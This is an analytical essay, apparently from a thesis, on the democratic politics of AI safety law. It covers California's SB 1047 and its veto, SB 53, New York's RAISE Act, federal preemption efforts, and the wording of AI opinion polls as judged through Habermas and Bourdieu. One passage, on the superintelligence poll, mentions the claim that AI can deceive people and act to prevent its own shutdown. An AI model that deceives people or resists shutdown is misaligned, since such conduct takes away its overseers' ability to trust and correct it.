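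The same bill also planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, but chose its planners differently. Its 14 planners would come from a pool that included ethicists, consumer advocates and trade unions representing affected workers. Legislators evidently knew how to bring a wider public into an AI institution, but they did so for the one that would share out computers, not the one that would oversee the dangers. In Habermas's terms, they treated access to computing as a practical question and catastrophic risk as a technical one.

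Outsiders also could not examine everything, because developers could redact their protocols to protect trade secrets or public safety, and the bill exempted the full versions from California's public records law. Legislators had to declare in the text that they were limiting the public's right of access. They argued that the documents might reveal how to do harm. That is plausible for a test of whether a model can help build a weapon, but less so for trade secrets. Without the bill, though, developers did not have to publish anything.

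### How the arguments changed the text

Public hearings left little time for argument. At the Assembly Judiciary Committee on 2 July, the chair, Ash Kalra, allowed each side two main witnesses with about two minutes each, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024). Everyone else could give only their name, organisation and position, so they could register support or opposition but not debate the bill.

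Early drafts of SB 1047 told developers to determine, before training, whether they could rule out hazardous capabilities. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Senate Judiciary Committee staff defended the draft in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), their analysis for the hearing of 2 April. They pointed out that developers only had to determine *whether* they could rule out the danger, and could go ahead with precautions if they couldn't. In June the Assembly committee's staff quoted the objection again and called the procedure confusing. The committee removed it, but did so by abolishing the exemption that the procedure led to, so every covered developer had to take the precautions. The Chamber can hardly have wanted that result, so lobbying strength doesn't explain it well.

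Advocates won some changes in the same way. The Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, wrote that big technology companies "should not be grading their own homework", and the Assembly committee made outside audits compulsory. The institute also wanted to drop the $500 million threshold for damage, but legislators kept it. Open-source developers, who publish models for others to download and alter, feared having to build a kill switch into software they no longer controlled. The committee limited the shutdown requirement accordingly.

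Legislators had more trouble with the claim the whole bill rested on. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, accused Wiener of forcing developers to engage in "speculative fiction" about machines out of control. In reply, the Senate committee's staff listed people who took the danger seriously, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the AI companies. This appeal to authority was reasonable, since a committee in Sacramento cannot run its own tests, and the companies' leaders had little to gain from inventing a risk that invited regulation. Still, legislators had to choose whom to believe on this point because they had no way to weigh the evidence themselves.

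The bill's biggest changes came in August. The Assembly Appropriations Committee had put it on the "suspense file", a list of costly bills that the committee goes through in one rapid session without testimony, and passed it on 15 August with amendments. These removed the Frontier Model Division, a new regulator that the board would have supervised, and replaced criminal penalties for lying to the state with civil ones. TechRepublic's *California Controversial AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported that developers now had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, instead of giving "reasonable assurance". In *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, Zeff (2024) traced much of this to Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Wiener told Zeff that he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and met the core concerns of Anthropic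 and many others in the industry.

Anthropic gave its reasons in a public letter, and some were good. It argued, for example, that the state should hold developers responsible for results rather than prescribe their methods before anyone knew which worked. But a company that the bill would regulate had far more influence at this stage than any member of the public. Habermas would call it *social power* if the company got its way through its economic weight, and *communicative power* if its reasons convinced others. Both probably contributed to the August amendments, but the record doesn't show how much. A few days after the amendments, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs".

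By then the dispute had spread beyond Sacramento. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, with OpenAI arguing that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. Elon Musk, who owned a rival AI company, supported it, as did Hinton and Bengio. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned in *Fortune* that it would hurt universities and small developers. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign, some of them contradicting their own employers. So did more than a hundred actors, directors and others from Hollywood.

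That meets all three parts of the definition of politicisation. Disagreement also grew in the legislature. According to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. In August the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9. Opinion only partly followed party. Most of those who voted for the bill were Democrats, and Republicans abstained in some of the early committees, but two Republicans voted for it in the Assembly and its most prominent opponents in Washington were Democrats.

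### On whose terms?

Advocates can argue that the process was democratic. Elected members held hearings, read objections from both sides and rewrote the bill ten times before voting on it in public. After the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024) claimed that the bill had put AI safety at the forefront of a national movement. The three groups and their allies also pointed to polls in which most Californians supported the bill.

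Critics can answer that legislators voted on terms that specialists had drafted. The computing threshold came from President Biden's 2023 executive order, and Wiener defended the duties on developers as modelled on best practices that leading companies had "pioneered". Staff in both committees quoted the pause letter's questions about jobs and propaganda, as well as TechEquity, a California campaign group that wanted people affected by AI to have a say in shaping it. The bill did nothing about these concerns. Early drafts did contain one rule about economic power, which required the owners of large models and computing clusters to publish their prices and not to favour some customers over others. Economic Security California Action had argued for it, saying that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the resources everyone else needed. The rule is missing from the final bill.

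This criticism is fair about SB 1047 but less so about the legislature as a whole. Californian legislators considered dozens of AI bills that year, on subjects including deepfakes and discrimination, and Newsom signed more than a dozen in September. A single bill need not deal with every question about AI, and the session's record suggests that attention to catastrophes did not displace other issues.

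The critics have a stronger case on the last row of the table. The Assembly committee's staff reassured readers that the bill would neither ban models above a certain size nor require a licence to build them. Nobody in either house got to vote on whether companies should build such systems at all, although that question came first in the pause letter. A ban would surely have got almost no votes, as advocates would say, but even a losing proposal can make legislators explain why they oppose it.

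Even so, the central issue in SB 1047 was practical. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* described it as whom to blame when somebody uses an AI to cause harm. Engineers can estimate how likely such harm is, but they can't measure whether the company or the user should be responsible for it, because that depends on what people think a company owes to strangers. Legislators argued about it in public for months, and both houses decided that the company should be responsible if it had not taken reasonable care.

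### The veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that the state might well have to act alone while Congress did nothing. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for important decisions, and would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

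Newsom was repeating an argument that the Chamber of Commerce's coalition had made in April, that the definition was both too broad and too narrow because small models could be riskier than large ones. Wiener's answer, which the Senate staff had quoted, was that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing used to train it, so size is a sensible way to choose which models to test, whatever the tests then find. Newsom did not address that answer or propose to cover the small models whose omission troubled him. But his point about settings and decisions resembles what critics of AI safety such as Timnit Gebru have long argued, that AI does harm where institutions use it on people. People outside technology companies could also think SB 1047 was too narrow for that reason.

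He then argued that regulation must keep pace with the technology and rest on "empirical evidence and science" and an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He praised efforts "led by experts" and said he would work with the legislature, federal partners, technology experts, ethicists and academics. He did not include the public in that list, though he said he was acting to protect it.

The legislature could have overridden the governor's veto with two-thirds of each house, but it let the veto stand. In August the bill had received enough votes for an override in the Senate, but it was six short of the 54 needed in the Assembly. California's legislature had not overridden a governor for more than forty years.

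### The expert panel and SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts would help the state work out rules for frontier models. Li led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court and then president of the Carnegie Endowment. Two elected houses had passed a bill, and the governor had stopped it and handed the subject to specialists, so it looks as though the bill's opponents were the ones who depoliticised AI.

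There is a good deal to support that. Newsom treated the dispute as one about evidence, but part of it was about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts a company. Waiting too long could kill many people, and acting too early could hold back useful inventions. Researchers can estimate the danger, but they have no special authority to say who should bear the consequences if the estimate is wrong. The group also didn't look neutral, since Li had campaigned against the bill and had just founded an AI company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that had fought the bill hard.

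But Newsom is an elected politician who gave his reasons publicly under his own name, and Californians could hold the veto against him. His panel had no binding power. It published a draft for comment in March 2025 and completed its report in June. Li and her colleagues recommended that developers disclose more, that outsiders check their claims, and that the law protect whistleblowers, which is not what an opponent of regulation would have wanted. They cited tobacco companies, which knew their products were harmful and hid this from the public. This is a somewhat Habermasian point, since people can't argue about reasons they aren't allowed to see.

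Wiener then rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, to fit the report. It had passed the Senate by 37 votes to 0, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* (2025). At a hearing in July, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would have to publish and follow them, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

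SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its fuller duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and it does not require developers to be able to shut a model down or to undergo audits.

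SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 but more democratic in one respect. A state department reviews the law's definitions each year but can only recommend changes, so the legislature has to vote on any new threshold.

The history of the audit requirement suggests that Li's panel was not responsible for weakening the legislation. The panel had recommended outside checks and Bauer-Kahan's committee had written them into SB 53, but legislators removed them during the final bargaining. The panel's responsibility for the loss of the release ban is harder to judge, because after the veto Wiener had every reason to write a bill that Newsom would sign, whatever the experts recommended. It seems that the veto removed the ban from the agenda, and that the panel then gave everybody a respectable subject, disclosure, on which they could agree without returning to the ban.

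### New York and the federal override

New York legislators had meanwhile gone further, passing the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act by large majorities in both houses in June 2025. Alex Bores, a State Assembly member and former software engineer, and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the bill. Like SB 1047, it would have stopped large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

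Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it afterwards. New York governors can make such agreements with legislative leaders, and their staffs work out the changes in private. Hochul's version followed California's SB 53. It kept the duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, set up an office to oversee developers, lowered the fines and dropped the rule against releasing dangerous models. The legislature passed the changes in 2026, and the law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

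In California and New York, both houses of the legislature voted to ban the release of AI models that posed an unreasonable risk, and the governor removed the ban. Newsom explained his veto in a published message that anyone can criticise. Hochul negotiated the ban's removal, which left the public much less to criticise, although her law is the stricter of the two outcomes. Advocates could fairly cite both cases against anyone who blames them for taking AI out of democratic control.

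In Washington, opponents of state AI laws tried to stop state legislatures from deciding how to regulate AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a large budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia who had voted for it, admitted two weeks later that she hadn't known the clause was there and would have voted no if she had. An elected body had made the decision, but nobody can say that its members, let alone the public, had examined the reasons for it.

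Once people noticed the clause, it provoked a livelier argument than SB 1047 had. State attorneys general and Republican governors objected that Washington was taking power from the states. Child-safety groups and musicians feared for laws that protected children and singers' voices. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the clause. Catastrophic risk was only one of the reasons people gave for opposing it, and probably not the main one, so AI safety advocates can claim only part of the credit.

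The House clause set no safety standards of its own, so it would have left to the companies most of the questions that the states had begun to answer. A federal law that did set standards would not be depoliticisation, because it would move the decision to another elected body. There are serious arguments for a single federal rule. Fifty sets of requirements would be expensive, and small companies would find them harder to meet than Google would. Models also cross state lines, and voters in Texas have no say in what legislators in Sacramento decide.

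Supporters tried again late in 2025 to attach an override to a defence bill and failed. On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the justice department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his officials considered too burdensome, and called for proposed legislation to put to Congress. By the autumn of 2026 Congress had not passed any such legislation, and SB 53 remained in force. A president cannot repeal a state's law by order, so the task force has to persuade judges. They would decide whether a state law interferes with interstate commerce or federal law, not what AI companies owe the public.

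## Do the polls that advocates cite measure public opinion as Habermas understood it?

After the veto of SB 1047, its sponsors and their allies could cite polls in which most Californians supported the bill. The reply to the charge of depoliticisation relies heavily on polls, because few people testify at hearings or go on marches, whereas a good sample of a thousand can show roughly how a whole state would answer. But the bill's business opponents had a poll in which more people opposed the bill than supported it.

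### One bill in three wordings

According to The American Prospect, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, commissioned a poll in May 2024. David Binder Research surveyed 800 likely voters by phone and online for its *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). It found that 77 per cent supported the proposal, including 55 per cent who supported it strongly.

In August the California Chamber of Commerce, which led the business coalition against the bill, commissioned its own poll. In Rosenblatt's (2024) *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, 28 per cent of 1,005 likely voters supported the bill and 46 per cent opposed it.

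*2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports a poll that Daniel Colson and Dean Ball worded together. Colson directs the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for rules against catastrophic risks from AI. Ball was then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center and a sceptic of AI regulation. They wrote the questionnaire after critics attacked the wording of several earlier AIPI polls that were favourable to the bill.

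| | Sponsor's poll | Chamber's poll | Joint poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | 18–22 May | 9–12 August | 13–14 September |
| Sample | 800 likely voters | 1,005 likely voters | 1,018 likely voters |
| What the bill would do | Make companies test their most powerful systems before release and add "reasonable safeguards" if tests show a danger; let the attorney general hold them to account | Create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed"; make small start-ups pay up to tens of millions of dollars in fines | Require safety protocols, audits and certificates of compliance; create a state board; let the attorney general sue |
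| Dangers of AI mentioned | Disruption of the financial system, power cuts, biological weapons | None | Cyberattacks, biological weapons |
| Costs of the bill mentioned | None | Companies, investment and jobs leaving California | More power for a few companies, harm to open-source AI and to safety research |
| Result | 77% support | 28% support, 46% oppose, 26% neutral | 62% support, 25% oppose |

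Wiener called the Chamber's question a push poll, meaning one designed to change opinion instead of recording it, and said that it described "a made-up bill". A spokeswoman for the Chamber told The American Prospect that the wording came from the bill itself. Some of it did, since the version then before the Assembly still included a new state regulator and fines that could reach tens of millions of dollars. But only a company that had spent more than $100 million on training one model could face fines that large, and no "small startup" had spent that much. Respondents had also just read, in an earlier question, that AI might bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years.

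The sponsor's wording contains nothing that misleading, but respondents heard about power cuts and biological weapons and nothing about what the rules might cost or who objected to them. Most people will support safety tests when no cost is mentioned. Few of the bill's costs could have been quantified in May 2024, but the poll could have included its opponents' arguments and didn't.

Colson and Ball gave respondents the opponents' case first and the supporters' case second, at roughly equal length. The answers are the best evidence of what Californians would have said about the bill after a fair, one-minute introduction, and they favour the advocates. Even among Republicans, 53 per cent supported the bill.

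The joint poll also shows how much the results depend on who writes the opponents' arguments. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found in July that 57 per cent of 1,000 Californians agreed more with the supporters' arguments and 16 per cent with the opponents'. In early August the split was 70 to 16. AIPI had written both sides' arguments for those polls, and the opponents' included the charge that supporters were "fear mongering". When an actual opponent helped to write the opposing case, the split was 54 to 28. It narrowed to 48 to 33 when respondents also learnt who supported the bill (Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk) and who opposed it (Nancy Pelosi and the mayor of San Francisco). Time had passed and the samples differed, so the wording may not explain the whole change. But opposition doubled while support for the bill itself hardly moved.

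Answers about which government should make the rules depended almost entirely on the wording of the question. In the Chamber's poll, voters preferred the federal government to the state by 51 per cent to 25. In the joint poll, 47 per cent wanted California to take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 34 per cent wanted to leave the matter to Washington. When AIPI asked in July whether California should lead on regulating AI or avoid harsh regulations, 57 per cent chose leading. These results can all be true, because the same person may prefer a federal law, accept a Californian one as long as no federal law exists, and like the idea of California leading.

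The sense that developers should test dangerous models and answer for the consequences held up. In every poll where respondents heard what the bill was supposed to prevent, a clear majority supported it. In the one poll where they didn't, more than a quarter still supported it, and opponents were not a majority.

### From a survey to a mandate

AIPI says its role is to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and that it wants to pressure lawmakers to act. These aims affect how one should read its polls.

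The clearest case came in August 2024, when Anthropic was asking for amendments to SB 1047. On 4 and 5 August, AIPI asked 1,000 California voters about each disputed clause, and reported the results in *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic's Proposed Changes*. Respondents supported keeping the Frontier Model Division, the proposed new regulator (56 per cent to 16), barring companies from redacting their published safety protocols (51 to 25), and extending whistleblower protection to contractors (69 to 17). Colson said that policymakers must heed an "undeniable public mandate" for the bill as it stood.

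Ten days later the Appropriations Committee removed the Frontier Model Division, and the final bill let developers redact their protocols. If there was a mandate, the legislators didn't feel bound by it, and the voters did not protest. Most of the 56 per cent had probably not heard of the Frontier Model Division before they were asked about it. In the July poll, which also described it in a sentence, 34 per cent were not sure what they thought of it.

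Other campaigners use polls in the same way against individual politicians. In June 2026 the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, commissioned surveys in the districts of two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, whose bill was meant to stop states from regulating the development of AI models. The title of the group's press release, *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), is more a warning than a finding.

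### The superintelligence poll

The Future of Life Institute applied the method to a far larger question. Between 29 September and 5 October 2025, Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Of these, 64 per cent did not want "superhuman AI" built under present conditions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that only 30 per cent thought nobody should ever develop it, while the other 34 per cent would accept it after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe.

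The full results, in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), show that respondents first read a definition of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance" at virtually all mental tasks, such as inventing new technologies and designing better AI systems. They also read that many researchers expected it within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts, and that proponents promised enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. They then rated lists of benefits and risks. Two-thirds called possible human extinction a good reason not to build such AI, and two-thirds called solving major scientific challenges a good reason to build it. This introduction was more even-handed than the one either side gave in its first poll on SB 1047.

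The Future of Life Institute's account of the results is less even-handed. The summary of *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) puts support for the status quo of "fast, unregulated development" at only 5 per cent, counting only those who wanted companies to develop AI as quickly as possible. Respondents could also choose development through normal business processes, which arguably better describes what companies were doing. Bryson Gillette counted 16 per cent in favour of one of these two options for superhuman AI, which is still a small minority but three times as large.

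The policy answers also reflect less definite preferences than they appear to. Seventy-three per cent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until developers prove AI safe. Respondents rated each policy separately, so at least 37 per cent supported both. Regulation like that of pharmaceuticals and regulation like that of software were both among the three most popular options, although the two industries face very different rules. Respondents seem to have wanted caution and to have been willing to accept almost any policy that promised it.

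The Institute also reported that people who know more about AI want stricter rules. Bryson Gillette tested respondents' knowledge of what AI could already do, and 72 per cent of high scorers opposed building superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49 per cent of low scorers. But the answers counted as correct included that AI can deceive people and that it can act to prevent its own shutdown. Both may well be true, but they are also the facts that safety campaigners stress most, so people the campaigners had already convinced would have scored better. People who rated themselves as experts, or who worked in technology, were more open to letting companies decide.

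Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, presented the Institute's poll of 2,000 people in one country as humanity's judgement. He said developers had not been asking humanity if this was OK: "We did – and they think it's unacceptable."

### How much do people care?

Surveys by organisations with no bill to promote also find public concern about AI, but they seldom confirm support for the policies that advocates propose. From 22 to 28 June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent equally concerned and excited.

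The trend does not help the campaigners' case. According to Pew Research Center, the concerned share was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022, jumped to 52 per cent in 2023, and has stayed within two points of that figure since, through three years of bills, polls and protests. The jump came in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and the pause letter appeared, and the figures do not show how much each contributed. But a question about daily life is poorly suited to detecting changes in what people think about catastrophes.

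For *Americans and AI 2026*, another Pew survey, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) questioned 5,119 adults between 17 and 23 February. Sixty-three per cent said that AI was advancing too quickly, and 2 per cent said too slowly. Fifty-nine per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67 per cent had little or none in the government to regulate it effectively. In 2024, under President Biden, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. By 2026, under President Trump, the parties had changed places, with 61 per cent of Republicans and 74 per cent of Democrats lacking confidence. Many people evidently answered this question about AI according to their view of the president.

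Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), released in July and based on research with Bentley University, found that 39 per cent of Americans think AI does more harm than good, up from 31 per cent a year earlier but no higher than in 2023. Seventy-nine per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over ten years. In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) reported for Fox News that eight in ten registered voters favoured a careful approach but agreed little on who should regulate AI.

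Agreeing in this way takes no effort, and the respondent may never think of the matter again. Political scientists therefore separate agreement from salience, the first component of politicisation. Gallup measures salience with an open question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In the early autumn of 2026, 26 per cent named the government and 17 per cent inflation. Only 1 per cent gave an answer in the category of the advancement of computers and technology, and Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no separate row for AI.

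By contrast, in the sponsor's poll on SB 1047, 61 per cent of Californians called AI safety rules a "very important" priority for the state. The two surveys differ in place and date, but the main difference is who raises the subject. AIPI's July poll also suggests that the issue carried little weight with many voters, as 47 per cent said that a state representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote. AIPI itself conceded at the time that AI was less salient than other political issues.

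Gallup's question probably understates concern about AI. A person who fears that AI will take her job may answer "unemployment", and anything less urgent than the price of food ranks low in such a list. A memo that Public Citizen (2026), a consumer-rights group, circulated in April was more hopeful for advocates. It reported that 76 per cent of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI because its risks are so large. They would probably vote that way if the two candidates differed in nothing else, but real candidates differ on many other issues.

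### Habermas and Bourdieu against the pollsters

Habermas would deny that the polls measured public opinion even if they had neutral wording and large samples and ranked AI highly. He set out his reasons in the last part of *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962). Eighteenth-century writers had come to distinguish mere opinion, the habits and prejudices people happen to have, from public opinion, which people reached by reading and arguing and which therefore had some claim to be reasonable. He complained that twentieth-century researchers emptied this idea of its meaning by treating any group of people as a "public" and any attitude a person could express to an interviewer as an "opinion". A government can add up such replies to learn what its subjects will put up with. Public opinion defined this way remains something that rulers manage, even when it forces them to make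 concessions.

For Habermas, adding up private answers does not produce public opinion, because nobody has had to defend an answer to anyone who disagrees. He adopted the American sociologist C. Wright Mills's criteria for distinguishing a public from a mass. In a public, nearly as many people express opinions as receive them, and anyone can answer back at once. The authorities do not control the discussion, and the opinion it forms can lead to action, against them if necessary.

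The Chamber's poll fails Mills's test badly. A respondent who knew that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million could tick "strongly support", but she had no way to tell the other 1,004 respondents or Rosenblatt what she knew. The joint poll had better wording, but its respondents were in the same position. Only Colson and Ball argued with each other and had to find words that the other would accept.

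A poll can also serve as acclamation when the organisation that wants a result chooses the question, people approve, and the organisation presents their approval to politicians as the will of the public. Colson's mandate for the Frontier Model Division closely fits this description, as does the Chamber's use of its figures. The American Prospect reported that the Chamber got its result into a Politico newsletter before publishing the question.

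Pierre Bourdieu, the French sociologist, went further in a 1972 lecture, published the next year as "Public Opinion Does Not Exist". He doubted three assumptions that he said pollsters make: that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions carry equal weight, and that people agree that the questions are worth asking. He pointed out that people who feel that politics is not their business are more likely to give no answer, and that pollsters lose this information when they publish percentages of only those who replied. Many others, he said, answer questions they have never asked themselves, in terms that someone else supplies. He argued that politicians now claim the support of public opinion as they once claimed the support of God.

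AIPI's July survey supports much of this. To their credit, its pollsters offered "not sure" as an answer to most questions and reported how many people chose it. Twenty-two per cent weren't sure whether they supported the bill, including 25 per cent of women and 19 per cent of men, and 36 per cent of Black respondents and 19 per cent of white ones (AIPI, 2024), although the number of Black respondents in a sample of 1,000 Californians must have been small. When asked how their representative should vote, 38 per cent were not sure. Three questions later, the pollsters asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, without offering "not sure" as an answer. Sixty per cent said "just right", a higher share than had supported the bill.

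Bourdieu's argument is narrower than his title suggests. He thought people have dispositions, settled ways of reacting that come from their upbringing and social position, and that these become opinions only when a conflict forces people to take sides. The AI polls fit this distinction well. Unease about speed and distrust of companies appear regardless of who asks or how, so they are very likely real dispositions. Opinions on the Frontier Model Division, and on whether Sacramento or Washington should act, changed with the wording or had hardly formed.

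Defenders of polling can reply that elections also add up private choices that voters make alone, often about matters they know little of, and hardly anyone concludes that elections measure nothing. Habermas and Bourdieu could best answer that an election follows a campaign in which each side has had weeks to attack the other's account, and that voters know their choice will have consequences. A survey on SB 1047 met neither condition. This answer is weaker if most voters ignore the campaign.

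### The later Habermas

Habermas included surveys in his account of the public sphere in *Political Communication in Media Society*, a 2006 lecture. By then he described the public sphere as a layer of communication between parliaments and courts on one side and everyday conversation on the other. Politicians, lobbyists, experts, campaigners and journalists put forward positions. Audiences react, and pollsters and the media report the reactions back to everyone, including the audiences, who can then reconsider the views attributed to them.

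If this process works, it produces what he called *considered public opinions*, in the plural. They mark out the range of decisions that citizens would accept as legitimate, without settling what a government should do. In this account, a poll records opinion at one point in a continuing argument. The process needs media independent of those who want to use them, and citizens of all kinds who can respond. Habermas thought that poverty and political apathy often shut people out, and that those with money could turn their social power into influence over the media.

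The polls on SB 1047 do better by this standard. The Chamber published a figure, a journalist obtained the question, the bill's sponsors and a strategist criticised it in print, and critics of AIPI's wording got a joint poll that met their complaint. Californians could follow all of this. By September the combined results did mark out a range, since they made it hard to maintain that Californians opposed safety testing but did not show a settled wish for SB 1047 in particular. Newsom's veto message stayed within that range. He agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols but objected to the bill's way of requiring them. This doesn't show that he was following the polls.

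Very few people took part in the exchange, though. Campaigners, a trade body, a few journalists and a think-tank scholar argued over the wording. The several thousand respondents supplied the material for the argument but did not take part in it.

### Asking people after they have talked

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed a type of survey in the late 1980s that answers much of Habermas's objection. In a *deliberative poll*, organisers draw a random, representative sample and ask its members for their views. The participants then receive information on the arguments, discuss them in small groups and put questions to experts. At the end they answer the same questions again, which shows what they think once they have heard reasons and how far their views have changed. Organisers have used the method in more than 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to Democracy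 Technologies, and it helped bring about constitutional changes in Mongolia.

In October 2023, Fishkin's laboratory and Meta, the owner of Facebook, held the largest such event on AI, bringing together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how AI chatbots should deal with their users (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2024). People who had never used a chatbot began with different views from those who had, and were, for example, much less willing to let chatbots be offensive. After the discussions the gaps had generally narrowed, because both groups moved towards each other (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024). In all four countries participants rated the event at 8 out of 10 or higher.

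The most widely reported result was smaller. The share of the 393 American participants who thought that AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8 per cent before the forum to 54.4 per cent afterwards, a difference of about 18 people, according to NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI*.

Meta's forum and the superintelligence poll can be used to support opposite claims about how knowledge affects people's views of AI. The Future of Life Institute found that people who knew more about AI were warier of it, and Meta found that people who learnt more about AI came to like it slightly better. These findings are compatible, since the first concerned machines that surpass humans and the second concerned chatbots. But each organisation had a say in what counted as knowledge, and each got the result that suited it. Fishkin's method reduces this problem by letting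 participants question the experts and each other, but doesn't remove it. Someone still chooses the subject, and a company that asks the public how chatbots should behave has already decided that chatbots will exist.

In October 2025 the same laboratory ran a deliberative poll without that difficulty. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's AI law. That law concerns algorithms that help make decisions about people, such as those about jobs and loans, not frontier models. The organisers compared the participants with control groups who did not take part, which matters because opinions on AI may change within weeks for reasons unrelated to the discussion.

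The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation uses a cheaper method that falls between an ordinary survey and Fishkin's. Respondents read a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal before they answer, but they do so alone. In the summer of 2025 the program put a set of AI proposals to 1,202 adults. Its director, Steven Kull, concluded that the public was wary of government regulation but "clearly more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI". The survey found the same concern about unconstrained AI as quicker polls, along with a wariness of regulation that campaigners' headlines leave out.

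Fishkin's participants come closest to what Habermas meant, because they can answer back and have a reason to change their minds. But a few hundred people in a well-run discussion cannot form an opinion on behalf of millions who were not there. They can show the others which arguments persuaded people like them, though the others may not take notice. In the two Stanford events, the participants also did not make the decision. Meta kept it in one case and legislators kept it in the other. Citizens' assemblies try to connect discussion to decisions, since they are meant to advise or even bind a government.

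No comparable exercise supports the demand that has gone furthest. The statement that the Future of Life Institute released with its poll in October 2025 calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientific consensus that it will be safe. It gives no test for such buy-in. If 2,000 separate answers to an online questionnaire are enough to show that the public refuses, then another 2,000, collected after a successful advertising campaign by the companies, would be enough to show that it consents.

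## Who marches for a pause, and who pays for the campaigns?

Marching takes more commitment than answering a questionnaire, so protests give some idea of how much people care about stopping AI, which the polls could not show. Very few people turned up in 2025. PauseAI's London protest that summer drew a few dozen. Numbers grew in 2026, when students, unions and climate groups joined in, and the list of demands grew too.

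### Asking the companies to stop

In early September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and called on the company to give up the race towards superintelligence. He had helped found Stop AI, whose members had blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices there more than once. Police arrested several of them, and the group hoped that a trial would put the danger of extinction before a jury. A few days after Reichstadter began, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, started a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. According to Financial Express (2026), he wanted a freeze on AI development. Trazzi stopped after about a week and Reichstadter after about a month, and neither company did what they asked.

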